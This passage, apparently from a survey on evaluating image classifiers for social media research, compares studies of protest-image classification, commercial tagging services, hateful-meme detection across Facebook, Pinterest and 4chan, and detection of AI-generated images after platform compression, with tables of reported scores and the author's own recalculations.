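Kappa counts every difference in label as a full disagreement, so with four labels the coders disagree on 20 images. Merging labels removes 12 of these disagreements and raises kappa from 0.62 to 0.82.

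Those 12 images had barely lowered the intraclass correlation. They contribute 12 of the 52 points of squared difference, while the four flat contradictions contribute 36. Merging cuts the total from 52 to 8, a factor of 6.5, but it cuts the variance of the scores from 1.76 to 0.22, a factor of about 8, so the correlation falls from 0.85 to 0.82. A disagreement between two hesitant coders on opposite sides, which had counted as near agreement, now counts as much as one between two certain coders.

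With only two labels, the two statistics are almost the same calculation, so they are close in both the example and the protest data. The merged value is the relevant one for the classifiers because they never received the four labels.

Even so, a kappa of 0.81 leaves a fair amount of disagreement about a rare class. If protests were as common among the images with two labels as in the whole set, the coders disagreed on about 4% of those images, or about 2,400. Scoring one coder's labels against the other's would then give an F1 of about 0.83 for "protest".

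### Scoring the protest classifiers

The team trained its classifiers on 80% of the images and reported F1 for the protest class on the rest. It compared a vision transformer and a ResNet50, two kinds of neural network, with its own method, which lists the objects in a picture, such as people, flags and signboards, and classifies the picture from that list. It also tested a ResNet50 that one of its members and two other researchers had trained on different protest images for a 2017 paper. For the second column, the team repeated the whole analysis using only the images with "certain" labels.

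| Classifier | F1, all images | F1, certain labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 0.823 | 0.878 |
| ResNet50 | 0.749 | 0.792 |
| List of objects | 0.720 | 0.760 |
| ResNet50 from 2017 | 0.512 | 0.546 |

The vision transformer matches the labels about as well as one coder matches another. Leaving out images with uncertain labels raises all four scores without changing their order. This removes only 4% of the images but a quarter of the protest images, presumably the hardest quarter. The classifiers also learned from cleaner labels the second time, so the easier test doesn't explain the whole gain.

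Scholz and colleagues write that every classifier improved and that the ranking stayed the same. This is true of the four classifiers above, but in their full results for 35 classifiers, ten scores fell, each by less than 0.02, and some classifiers with similar scores swapped places.

The average also hides large differences between kinds of picture. The object-based method had an F1 of 0.94 on protests with flags, but only 0.41 on edited images and 0.36 on miscellaneous images with text, both common on social media.

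*Zero-Shot Protest Event Detection with Images and Large Multimodal Models* (2025) tests models that had no training on protest labels, using 26,142 protest images and a million random ones from Twitter. It has the models write captions in one test and classify the images directly in another. Larger models were better at recognizing pictures without a protest, but did not find significantly more protests.

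### Tags from Google, Microsoft and Amazon

Social scientists who lack the resources to train a classifier can send their images to a commercial tagging service, which returns the labels its model assigns to each one. Each company sets its own categories, so the researcher can't choose them. Berg and Nelimarkka, in *Is the World Different Depending on Whose AI Is Looking at It?*, compared Google Vision, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Rekognition and found that the three services label images differently.

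The services differ even in how many labels they return. Nelimarkka and Berg report in *Cross-Service Label Agreement Score* that Microsoft gave about ten labels per image, Google about 25 and Amazon more than 100. For one street scene, Google returned "daytime", "city", "road", "tree" and "lane". Microsoft also returned "city" and "road", but added a bus and a train.

Kappa needs a shared set of categories, so it doesn't work here. The two researchers instead matched each label from one service with the most similar label from another. They measured similarity with word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar contexts. "Cat" and "tiger" count as a near miss, and "cat" and "car" as a disagreement. Even on this lenient measure, about a quarter of the labels had no match.

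The measure may still be too lenient for some purposes. It counts "church" and "temple" as close because they occur in similar contexts, but a scholar of religion would care about the difference.

*Commercial image recognition representing religion* (Berg, 2024) gives the details of the comparison, which covered 26,230 images in eight sets, including news photographs, politicians' tweets and Reddit memes. Amazon's and Google's labels were each closer to Microsoft's than to each other's. The services disagreed on professional and amateur pictures alike, so better photographs would not solve the problem. *Reliable image labelling with computer vision* (Nelimarkka, 2025), a project report from September 2025, still describes the services' outputs as varying.

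Berg and Nelimarkka suggest two ways to work with such labels. Researchers who want to count things can use several services and drop any label on which the services agree too little. Those exploring a collection can keep all the labels and treat each service as a different perspective.

Dropping the disputed labels doesn't remove mistakes that the services share. In his dissertation, Berg checked how often each service gave any religious label to pictures of Christian worship and clergy.

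| Pictures | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Christians (79) | 73% | 68% | 58% |
| Black Christians (96) | 27% | 16% | 21% |

All three services did far worse on the pictures of Black Christians, and Google and Microsoft swapped places in the ranking. None of them returned the label "imam" in his tests, although quite a few of the pictures showed imams teaching in mosques. A researcher who kept only the labels the services agreed on would therefore find no imams in the collection.

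## Hateful memes: from a constructed test to Pinterest and 4chan

MAMI's organisers collected real memes from Twitter and Reddit. Two years earlier, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues at Facebook had instead constructed a set of 10,000 memes, described in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020), so that a classifier couldn't do well by looking at only the picture or only the text. Later studies tested whether classifiers trained on this set also work on memes from Pinterest, 4chan and other sites.

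### How Facebook built its memes

The team started from more than a million images posted in public social media groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and images that weren't memes left 162,000. Annotators then discarded memes that weren't in English or that broke rules on matters such as nudity. They also discarded memes with slurs, because a slur is hateful whatever the picture. About 46,000 memes remained.

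For each of these memes, annotators searched Getty Images' stock photo library for a picture that would preserve the meaning, and rebuilt the meme on it. If they found none, they dropped the meme. This solved a licensing problem, since Facebook didn't own the original pictures. It also gave the team an exact record of each meme's text, which it supplied to competitors with the picture.

Trained annotators then rated each new meme for hate speech, defined as an attack on people for characteristics such as race, religion, sex or disability. The majority vote set the label, and experts decided cases where annotators strongly disagreed. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.68. A separate group of annotators later matched the test labels 84.7% of the time.

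Finally, the annotators made harmless near-copies of the hateful memes by changing only the picture or only the text. In the team's example, a compliment on someone's smell is mean when the picture shows a skunk and harmless when it shows roses. Half of the test memes are hateful, 20% are near-copies with a new picture, 20% are near-copies with new text, and 10% are unrelated harmless memes.

A classifier that uses only the text must give a hateful meme and a copy with the same text the same label. If the originals of all the copies are in the test set, such a classifier can't get more than about 80% right. The text-only model that Kiela and colleagues tried got 62.8%, an image-only model got 52.7%, and the best model that used both got 69.5%. In the competition that followed, the model in *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (Velioglu and Rose, 2020)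 got 76.5% and placed third among 3,173 participants.

The near-copies didn't remove every shortcut. Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) point out in *Memes in the Wild* that a winning team exploited a simple statistical bias in how Facebook generated the set.

### Three steps from Facebook to Pinterest

Memes on a platform don't come with their text typed out. A classifier that needs the text must first run optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads text from pictures and makes mistakes. Kirk and colleagues wanted to know how much of a classifier's score depends on the supplied text and how much on the Facebook memes themselves. They collected 2,840 memes from Pinterest in the spring of 2021 and compared seven models on three samples, each 37% hateful:

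1. 540 Facebook memes with the supplied text
2. the same 540 memes with text read by an OCR program, Tesseract
3. a matching sample of Pinterest memes, also read by Tesseract

Five of the models came from Facebook, which had trained them on its own memes. Late Fusion averages the scores of a text classifier and an image classifier, while Concat BERT and MMBT-Grid combine text and image at an earlier stage. The other two models use CLIP and take only the image as input. One picks whichever of two descriptions, "a meme" or "a hatespeech meme", is closer to the image. The other is a linear classifier that Kirk and colleagues trained on CLIP's features of the Facebook memes. The table gives F1 for the hateful class.

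| Model | Facebook, supplied text | Facebook, OCR text | Pinterest, OCR text | Change from OCR | Change from new memes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, linear classifier | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.569 | 0 | +0.013 |
| CLIP, two descriptions | 0.509 | 0.509 | 0.543 | 0 | +0.034 |
| Late Fusion | 0.499 | 0.471 | 0.377 | −0.028 | −0.094 |
| Text only | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.327 | −0.088 | +0.007 |
| MMBT-Grid | 0.396 | 0.328 | 0.351 | −0.068 | +0.023 |
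| Concat BERT | 0.321 | 0.278 | 0.184 | −0.043 | −0.094 |
| Image only | 0.226 | 0.226 | 0.351 | 0 | +0.125 |

Late Fusion's score fell by 0.122 in total, with about a quarter of the drop from OCR and the rest from the move to Pinterest. The text-only model's decline came entirely from OCR. Averaged over the four models that use text, OCR lowered the score by 0.057 and the move to Pinterest lowered it by 0.040. Kirk and colleagues write that all three models that combine text and image did worse on Pinterest than on Facebook memes with OCR text, but MMBT-Grid did slightly better on Pinterest.

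The top three models kept their ranks throughout. The image-only model rose from last to a tie for fourth, and the text-only model fell from fourth to sixth. With 200 hateful memes in each sample, an F1 near 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.03, so most of the gaps among the lower models on Pinterest could be due to chance. The linear CLIP classifier's gain could be too, so its performance is best described as steady.

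The last column of the table may reflect a change in how well the text was read as well as a change of images. Tesseract may read Pinterest memes worse than Facebook memes, which all have white capitals with a black edge. Kirk and colleagues typed out the text of 100 Pinterest memes and found that another program, EasyOCR, came closer to it than Tesseract did (similarity of 0.67 against 0.58, where 1 is identical). Some of the loss on Pinterest might therefore disappear with a better OCR program. A fourth sample of Pinterest memes with hand-typed text would have been useful.

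The Pinterest and Facebook memes also differ in format. Kirk and colleagues trained a classifier to sort memes by type, and it labelled 15.3% of the Pinterest memes as plain text and 7.4% as screenshots. It also put 4.4% of the Facebook memes in these two classes, although Facebook's set contains neither type, so the true combined share on Pinterest is probably about a fifth. A model trained only on captioned photographs has had no examples of either type.

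### Calling every meme hateful

Most of the F1 scores in the table are lower than the score of a program that calls every meme hateful. Most classifiers had the same problem with UnsafeBench's sexual images. If a program instead flags a random share q of the memes without looking at them, and a share π of all memes is hateful, its precision is π and its recall is q, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi q}{\pi + q}$$

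A program that flags memes at random gets its highest expected F1 score by flagging all of them. With 200 hateful memes among 540, that score is 400/740 = 0.54. On the Facebook memes, only the linear CLIP classifier beats this baseline. On Pinterest, the other CLIP model also beats it, by 0.003.

A model that scores below the baseline may still have learned something about which memes are hateful. Suppose one flags 80 of the 200 hateful memes and 60 of the 340 harmless ones. Its F1 is 160/(140 + 200) = 0.47, below the baseline, but 57% of the memes it flags are hateful, compared with 37% of all memes. Lowering its threshold until it flags everything would raise its F1 to 0.54. Low F1 scores like these therefore depend heavily on each model's threshold. Kiela and colleagues had recommended AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, as the main metric for the Facebook set.

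The formula also suggests a simple explanation for the rise in the image-only model's F1. A program that flags memes at random would match the model's two scores, 0.226 and 0.351, by flagging 16% and 33% of them respectively. The model's AUC in the original Facebook tests was 0.54, barely above chance, so it may have flagged twice as many Pinterest memes without recognizing hate any better.

### Labels from search keywords

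Kirk and colleagues labelled the Pinterest memes by search term instead of judging each one. They labelled memes hateful if they came from searches for words such as "sexist", "offensive" and "vulgar", or one of several insults for women, and harmless if they came from searches for words such as "funny", "wholesome" and "food". When they checked 50 memes with each label by hand, 40 of the hateful labels and 47 of the harmless labels were correct.

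If these rates hold for the whole sample of 540, then 160 of the 200 memes labeled hateful are hateful, and about 20 of the other 340 are too. A perfect classifier would flag those 180 memes and get an F1 of 320/(180 + 200) = 0.84 against the labels.

Label errors also lower the scores of weaker classifiers. The model above with an F1 of 0.47 matches Late Fusion's score on Facebook memes with OCR text. If it recognized Pinterest memes equally well, it would score about 0.42 against the keyword labels. That drop would account for about half of Late Fusion's loss of 0.094. The share could be larger or smaller, depending on Late Fusion's precision and recall, which Kirk and colleagues don't report.

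The keywords also changed what counts as "hateful". A vulgar meme isn't necessarily hate speech under Facebook's definition. Pinterest blocks searches for racist memes, so the hateful memes collected there are mostly about women or in bad taste, while the Facebook set also covers race and religion. The move to Pinterest therefore combines two of the three kinds of distribution shift. It excludes the third, a change in the share of hateful memes, because Kirk and colleagues held that share constant.

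CLIP may have benefited from the keyword labels. It learned from about 400 million web images and their accompanying text, and the Pinterest search relies on the descriptions and tags that users attach to images. CLIP might therefore match these labels well even where a careful annotator would disagree. Shared mistakes of this kind helped supervised classifiers on ImageNet, but nobody has tested for them here.

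### 4chan

In *Feels Bad Man*, Jennifer, Tahmasbi and colleagues (2022) removed OCR errors by correcting the extracted text by hand. They trained UNITER, one of the strongest models in Facebook's competition, on Facebook's 8,500 training memes and tested it on 1,751 memes from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, of which 750 were hateful.

| UNITER trained on | Tested on | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
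|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook memes | 1,751 4chan memes | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 4chan memes | 400 other 4chan memes | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A classifier that labeled every meme hateful would have had an F1 of 0.60 on the first test. The AUC of 0.56 is more informative because it doesn't depend on a threshold, and it is close to chance. A similar model trained on Facebook memes had an AUC of 0.78 on Facebook's own test. This gap is stronger evidence of a failure to transfer than the Pinterest result, because it appeared even with clean text.

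The second row shows that the 4chan memes are not inherently hard to classify. But an F1 of 0.95 is suspiciously high for a question on which people often disagree. Popular memes circulate in many variants, so near-copies may be in both the training and test sets. The model may have learned to recognize particular characters from 4chan, which would help little on another platform.

*FigMemes* (Liu, Geigle and colleagues, 2022) contains 5,141 memes from the same board, collected from 2017 to 2021 without using keywords, so the mix of topics is closer to the natural one. Three annotators marked which of six kinds of figurative language, such as irony or metaphor, each meme used, and the labels were set by majority vote. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. An image-only classifier built on CLIP features had the best macro F1, 48.0%, ahead of the best model with text and image (46.7%) and the best text-only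 model (34.1%).

Liu and colleagues also tested transfer on MAMI's memes. They trained five models to identify the types of misogyny in memes made from photographs, then tested them on drawn memes such as cartoons. The models lost between 15 and 24 points of F1, but their ranking didn't change. It also stayed the same when the team trained the models on some topics and tested them on two others. A linear classifier on CLIP features came first each time, as it had on Pinterest. The ranking was less stable on the 4chan memes and when the models were trained on drawn memes, but in those tests most of the models had started within a few points of each other.

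### Whether the text or the picture transfers

Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Text or Image?* that only the text of a meme carries over between platforms, which would let developers concentrate on it. Classifiers trained on hateful text alone did about as well on memes from new sources as classifiers trained on memes. Adding machine-written descriptions of the pictures lowered F1 by 0.02 on average.

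The other studies don't fit this well. On Pinterest the best models used only the picture, and in MAMI the text classifier fell from first on held-back training memes to last on the test set. Jennifer and colleagues also found the pictures more informative than the text. Whether pictures or text are more informative probably depends on the model and on how the memes were chosen. Facebook's annotators removed slurs and put every caption on a stock photo, so a model trained on those memes has little chance to learn the recurring characters and symbols of 4chan. CLIP's pretraining data probably included many such pictures.

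### Large models across several sets of memes

Newer classifiers still lose much of their accuracy on memes from a set they weren't trained on. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026) introduces the classifier MemePIVOT and compares it with earlier ones. Three of the classifiers have scores on both PrideMM, the set of memes about LGBTQ+ people they were trained on, and Facebook's memes.

| Classifier | Accuracy on PrideMM | Accuracy on Facebook memes |
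|---|---|---|
| MemePIVOT | 76.9% | 61.1% |
| MemeCLIP | 75.1% | 57.8% |
| HarMDetect | 73.5% | 54.6% |

All three lost between 15 and 19 points, and their order stayed the same. Large vision-language models have a similar problem after training on one set. According to *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025), a LLaVA model fine-tuned on the Facebook memes fails to generalise to HarMeme, a set of memes about COVID-19.

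Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *FBHM*, compared general-purpose models on the Facebook set, MAMI's yes/no question and a new set. To build the new set, they made 500 memes using 25 techniques, such as sarcasm, distorted lettering or hate hidden in algebra, and produced ten versions of each by changing the group it targets. Two thirds of the memes are hateful. The table gives macro F1 in percent, with accuracy on the new set in the last column.

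| Model | Facebook | MAMI | FBHM | FBHM, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6 | 84.8 | 50.2 | 58.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.0 | 81.8 | 52.4 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.3 | 78.6 | 46.0 | 54.8 |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.9 | 74.1 | 46.8 | 56.7 |
| Pixtral | 58.7 | 63.8 | 41.5 | 65.4 |
| Calling every meme hateful | 32.9 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 66.7 |

The models rank in the same order on Facebook's constructed memes and MAMI's real ones, and on the new set only models with adjacent ranks swap places. Every model did better on the real memes than on Facebook's. The constructed test seems harder for models that weren't trained on it, which isn't surprising because its makers removed the easy cases and added near-copies.

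Ranked by accuracy, Pixtral goes from last to first on the new set, because it calls nearly everything hateful and two thirds of the memes are. Labelling every meme hateful would be at least as accurate as any of the models. Bhaskar and colleagues take the low scores as proof that the models rely on quirks of the older sets. The scores are also low because the team chose techniques that current models consistently mishandle. They may also be partly due to where the models draw the line between hateful and harmless. When the team used 500 example memes to adjust Qwen3-VL's internal activations, without changing its weights, its macro F1 rose from 46.0% to 72.8%.

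Training on the Facebook memes raised Qwen3-VL's score there from 68.3% to 74.1%, moving it slightly above GPT-5-mini, but lowered its score on MAMI from 78.6% to 74.1%, more than ten points below GPT-5-mini. InternVL3.5 also gained on Facebook and lost on MAMI, while Pixtral did the reverse. A buyer using only the Facebook results would choose the trained Qwen3-VL over GPT-5-mini, although it does worse on MAMI's real memes about women.

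Xing, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?*, tested models on 2,455 real memes from X, 4chan and the Chinese platform Weibo. LLaVA-7B labeled every meme hateful, which gives a baseline F1 of 69.9% because 53.7% of the memes were hateful. Google's Gemini 3 got an F1 of 57.6%. Of the memes it flagged, 93% were hateful, but it caught only 42% of the hateful memes. Accuracy reverses the ranking, with Gemini 3 at 67.0% and LLaVA-7B at 53.7%. Showing the models the post that accompanied each meme raised Gemini 3's F1 to 70.8%, just above the baseline.

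Qwen2.5-VL-7B had the highest F1, 91.0%, but it was also one of the three models that proposed the labels. When the three models largely agreed, the researchers' system accepted the label automatically. People decided the other cases, and three graduates then voted on every remaining meme. Even with these human checks, a model has an advantage on memes it helped to label. The researchers also discarded memes that stayed ambiguous, so the test is easier than sorting everything on the three platforms.

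*From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared models on memes originally made in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish, and even the best model's scores varied widely between languages. Classifiers trained on memes in one language did well on closely related languages and poorly on distant ones. General-purpose models performed more evenly across languages. Translating the captions into English first, a common shortcut in moderation, made every model worse. In one Arabic meme, a partner complains during a quarrel that "you made me hate girls". Arabic speakers read this as harmless exaggeration, but in English translation it looks like hatred of women.

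## Detecting AI-generated images on social media

Researchers who test detectors of AI-generated images, which the field calls "fakes", label each picture by where it came from rather than by annotators' votes. Unlike the hatefulness of a meme, which depends on who judges it, a picture's origin is a matter of fact, but people often can't tell by looking whether a computer program made it.

### How well people can tell

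In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues tested 192 people on pictures from their dataset, RRDataset. One group saw everyday scenes and the other saw news subjects such as wars, disasters and politics. Each person judged 120 pictures, half of them fake, with no time limit. A third of the pictures were in their original form, a third had passed through social media platforms, and a third had been "re-digitised", meaning printed or shown on a screen and then scanned or photographed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

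| Pictures | Fakes | Real pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday, original | 64.9 | 81.7 |
| Everyday, shared | 46.9 | 71.6 |
| Everyday, re-digitised | 42.0 | 83.5 |
| News, original | 46.2 | 84.2 |
| News, shared | 23.3 | 79.1 |
| News, re-digitised | 29.2 | 65.2 |

Majority voting would make such labels less accurate, as it does whenever most people are wrong. If each person independently identifies 23% of the shared news fakes, a majority vote of three people would identify only 14%.

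The participants then looked at a few extra examples and took a second test. They recognized 56% of the fakes, up from 42%, and 82% of the real pictures, up from 78%. The study describes no group that repeated the test without the examples, so practice may explain part of the gain.

At the end, 89% of the news group said they lean towards "AI-generated" when they can't decide, which the researchers call a crisis of trust. But in both tests, the same people had called only about 30% of the pictures AI-generated, although half were, so their test answers don't match the tendency they reported.

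### Labels from a picture's origin

Researchers can be surest that an image is fake when they generate it themselves. For *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) generated 320,000 images with eight programs and took 100,000 photographs from two existing collections. They count all the photographs as real, including some that had gone through AI-based enhancement, so the labels of the enhanced photographs are certain only because of how the team defined "real".

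RRDataset contains 10,000 fakes and 10,000 real pictures, and many of the real ones come from news agencies, the United Nations and the Red Cross. A picture keeps its label whatever happens to it, so a photograph of a screen showing a fake is still labeled fake. For the news subjects, the team generated 48,000 pictures and kept 6,000, dropping those that matched their prompts poorly or failed a check for unsafe content. The paper mentions the safety check only for the fakes, so blood in a war picture might be a clue that the picture is real.

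Labels are less certain for pictures that researchers find online. *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Konstantinidou, Papadopoulou et al., 2025) presents ITW-SM, a set of 10,000 pictures from Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X. The real half comes from verified accounts and the fake half from accounts that regularly post AI-generated pictures, but either kind of account can post both real and generated pictures. The researchers checked every label by hand, which helps little against a convincing fake. The two halves also come from different kinds of people, so a detector could score well by recognizing the style of AI art accounts.

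Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, introduced AIGIBench, which has 23 sets of fakes from known programs and two sets from the web. For one of the web sets, SocialRF, they searched X, Facebook and Reddit for hashtags such as #aiart and #fakephoto. Some users probably put #fakephoto on pictures they edited by hand. Kirk and colleagues found that similar keyword labels were wrong for one in five of the "hateful" memes they checked on Pinterest.

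Meta's labels are the least certain. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models*, count a post as AI-generated if its text or comments contain terms such as "Midjourney" or "AI art", or if an earlier version of their model suggests such a term. All other posts count as not AI-generated. The team then grouped similar posts and had people confirm the main groups. A fake that the commenters, the earlier model and the reviewers all miss is labelled "real", so the evaluation does not penalize the model for missing the fakes that are hardest to spot.

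### What platforms do to a picture

Social media platforms alter the pictures people share. According to Dell'Anna and colleagues, Facebook shrinks pictures wider than 720 pixels, X shrinks those wider than 1,200, and Telegram limits the height to 800. All three also recompress pictures as JPEG, a format that saves space by discarding fine detail. Many detectors depend on this detail because image generators leave faint, regular patterns in it.

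To measure the damage, TrueFake uploaded 60,000 of its pictures to each platform and downloaded them again. It had trained six detectors on pictures that had never been on a platform, with fakes from only two of the eight generators. CLIP-D and P2G use CLIP, the two R50 detectors use a ResNet50 network, MISLNet comes from research on photo manipulation, and NPR uses the relationships between neighbouring pixels. The table shows the share of pictures that each detector got right, averaged over the three platforms. The results for fakes are also averaged over the eight generators, and those for real pictures over the two photograph collections.

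| Detector | Fakes, before | Fakes, after | Real, before | Real, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-D | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| P2G | 0.91 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| R50-E2P | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| R50-ND | 0.79 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| MISLNet | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| NPR | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

CLIP-D still caught the largest share of fakes, while P2G fell from second to fifth. MISLNet rose from fifth to third, but this isn't an improvement, because it flagged more real pictures as well as more fakes, including 39% of the real ones.

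X is a useful control because it does not alter images of up to 768 by 768 pixels, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates images of 512 by 512. The detector NPR caught 43% of these images both before sharing and after sharing on X, but 8% after Facebook and 6% after Telegram. This is good evidence that processing by Facebook and Telegram caused the drop.

Dell'Anna and colleagues attribute P2G's losses to its training, which, unlike CLIP-D's, included no JPEG compression. That is probably part of the explanation, but the kind of fake matters too, since P2G stopped detecting nearly all the faces made by StyleGAN programs but lost only about 8 points on fakes from newer diffusion models.

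RRDataset is a harsher test, in which every picture went through two to six rounds of sharing on eight services, including WhatsApp, WeChat and Instagram. The evaluation covers 17 detectors, nearly all fine-tuned on part of RRDataset, and ten vision-language models used without further training. Half of the pictures are fake, so accuracy is the average of the accuracy on real pictures and the accuracy on fake ones, and a detector that labels everything real gets 50%. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the rank among the 17 detectors in brackets.

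| Detector | Original | Shared | Re-digitised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNF | 94.8 (1) | 92.7 (3) | 50.0 (17) |
| DRCT-ConvB | 94.5 (2) | 94.0 (2) | 80.3 (1) |
| DIRE | 94.0 (3) | 94.1 (1) | 50.2 (16) |
| SAFE | 93.3 (4) | 49.9 (17) | 50.6 (15) |
| AIDE | 78.9 (9) | 76.7 (6) | 79.6 (2) |
| GramNet | 78.0 (10) | 77.6 (4) | 70.7 (3) |
| GPT-4o (not ranked) | 94.5 | 84.7 | 73.1 |

The 17 detectors ranked differently on shared and re-digitised pictures than on the originals. The rank correlation with the original pictures is 0.35 for shared pictures and −0.11 for re-digitised ones. Ranks near the bottom mean little because several detectors there perform at chance, but DNF fell from first to last, and SAFE detected 98.3% of the original fakes and 0.9% of the shared ones.

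DNF and DIRE both rely on diffusion models, which evidently helped when images were compressed but not when they were photographed from a screen. Four detectors score within two points of each other on the original images, but only one still performs well after either change. A buyer who tested only the originals would miss this difference.

The ranking of the vision-language models changed less across the three sets of images. GPT-4o scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the original images (94.5% to 89.9%) and the shared ones (84.7% to 83.7%), while Claude scored higher by less than a percentage point on the re-digitised ones.

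Distorting an image can also remove information that detectors need to tell real images from generated ones, which lowers AUC, a metric that doesn't depend on a threshold. In *REALIS* (2026), distorting the test images lowered the average AUC of detectors trained on that dataset from 0.87 to 0.65. The average for vision-language models fell from 0.73 to 0.59, and the average for ready-made detectors fell from 0.72 to 0.54, which is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

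### New generators and new kinds of picture

A detector can also fail on a clean image from an unfamiliar generator. AIGIBench trained 11 detectors on fake images of cars, cats, chairs and horses from ProGAN, an early generator, and Stable Diffusion 1.4. All 11 were more than 96% accurate on new ProGAN images. The next table compares six of them on the average of all 25 test sets and on the two sets from the web, the second of which, CommunityAI, comes from AI art sites. Each set is half fake, and the ranks are among all 11 detectors.

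| Detector | ProGAN | All 25 sets | SocialRF | CommunityAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 100.0 | 79.9 (1) | 58.0 (3) | 54.2 (6) |
| AIDE | 97.2 | 77.6 (2) | 57.8 (4) | 54.1 (7) |
| LaDeDa | 99.8 | 73.4 (3) | 58.6 (2) | 54.5 (4, tied) |
| CLIPDetection | 98.4 | 72.5 (4) | 54.4 (7) | 67.0 (1) |
| NPR | 99.4 | 67.9 (6) | 59.1 (1) | 54.0 (8) |
| ResNet-50 | 99.1 | 61.9 (9) | 55.3 (6) | 52.5 (10) |

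The best result on social media pictures is 59.1%, and the leading detectors have very similar scores. CLIPDetection has the only large lead in the last two columns, on CommunityAI, where it caught 51% of the fakes and the others in the table caught less than 10%.

SocialRF combines several causes of detector error. Its fakes came from unknown generators, show different subjects from the training pictures, and had already gone through a platform's compression. Li, Yan and colleagues also removed obvious fakes by hand, which makes the test harder than detecting fakes in an ordinary feed.

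The detectors are erratic even on the sets from known programs, where no platform is involved. SAFE caught 99.8% of the fakes from FLUX.1, released in 2024, but only 1.8% of those from DALL-E 3, released a year earlier.

In *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison, testing 16 detection methods in 23 released versions on 12 datasets, with no further training and a fixed threshold of 0.5. The rank correlation between pairs of datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.87, with a median of 0.52, and most detectors moved by more than ten places from one dataset to another. Only Community-Forensics, which was trained on images from a very wide range of generators, kept a fairly steady rank. It came first on eight datasets and averaged 78%. One of the 12 datasets comes from the same project as this detector,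 which may have helped it there.

Average accuracy fell from about 79% on generators released in 2020 and 2021 to about 38% on those from 2024. Accuracy also depended heavily on training data. Three versions of the detector AIDE, each trained on different fakes, averaged 66%, 63% and 57%, and they were about 50 points apart on one set of recent generators.

Some of the instability probably comes from the test sets. SAFE's accuracy ranges from 3% to 99.8%. On a set with equal numbers of real and fake pictures, a detector that calls everything real still gets 50%, so a score of 3% almost certainly means that the set contains hardly any real pictures. Ren and colleagues write that they balanced their test sets, but they can't have balanced all of them. On a set of fakes alone, accuracy is just recall, so a difference in a detector's rank between such a set and a balanced one can reflect the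 change of metric as well as the change of pictures.

Konstantinidou and colleagues compared four detectors and Gemma 3, a general vision-language model from Google, on ITW-SM and on Synthbuster, a clean set of fakes from nine generators. For the first two columns of figures, the four detectors were trained only on low-resolution laboratory images. For the last column, the team added 600,000 AI-generated pictures from Twitter and as many ordinary photographs to the training data. The figures are AUC, with ranks in brackets.

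| Model | Synthbuster, laboratory training | ITW-SM, laboratory training | ITW-SM, Twitter pictures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 0.950 (1) | 0.835 (2) | 0.982 (1) |
| SPAI | 0.939 (2) | 0.789 (4) | 0.981 (2) |
| DMID | 0.813 (3) | 0.800 (3) | 0.923 (3) |
| Gemma 3, no training | 0.706 (4) | 0.840 (1) | 0.840 (4) |
| NPR | 0.560 (5) | 0.549 (5) | 0.775 (5) |

With laboratory training, the two best detectors scored 0.12 and 0.15 lower on social media images, and Gemma rose from fourth to first. After the four detectors were trained on Twitter pictures, they and Gemma ranked in the same order as on Synthbuster. A comparison between a specialist detector and a general model therefore depends heavily on the specialist's training images.

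### What accuracy and AUC hide

AIGIBench reports accuracy on real and fake pictures separately. Its FaceSwap test, which uses pictures where a program has put one person's face on another's body, shows why this matters. ResNet-50 was right on 96.5% of the real pictures and 0% of the fakes. Its accuracy is about 48% on a balanced test, but it would be 95.5% on a feed where one picture in a hundred is a face swap, even though the detector would catch none of them. Seven of the 11 detectors caught fewer than 3% of the face swaps.

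Detectors often fail by labeling fakes as real. When the AIGIBench pictures were strongly compressed, SAFE labeled every picture real, so its accuracy on real pictures rose from 96.8% to 100% while the share of fakes it caught fell from 63% to 0%.

AUC avoids this problem, but it doesn't show whether a fixed threshold still works. Suppose a detector gives fakes scores between 0.6 and 0.9 and real pictures scores between 0.1 and 0.4. If a platform's compression halves every score, fakes score 0.30 to 0.45 and real pictures 0.05 to 0.20. Every fake still scores higher than every real picture, so the AUC is still 1, but a threshold of 0.5 now catches no fakes.

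Milder versions of this occur in practice. On a set of faces from the website Which Face Is Real, LaDeDa had an average precision of 86.9%, where guessing would give 50%, but its accuracy was 58.5% because it detected only 19% of the fakes at its usual threshold. Ren and colleagues found several combinations of detector and dataset with an AUC above 0.8 and an accuracy below 50%.

### When fakes are rare

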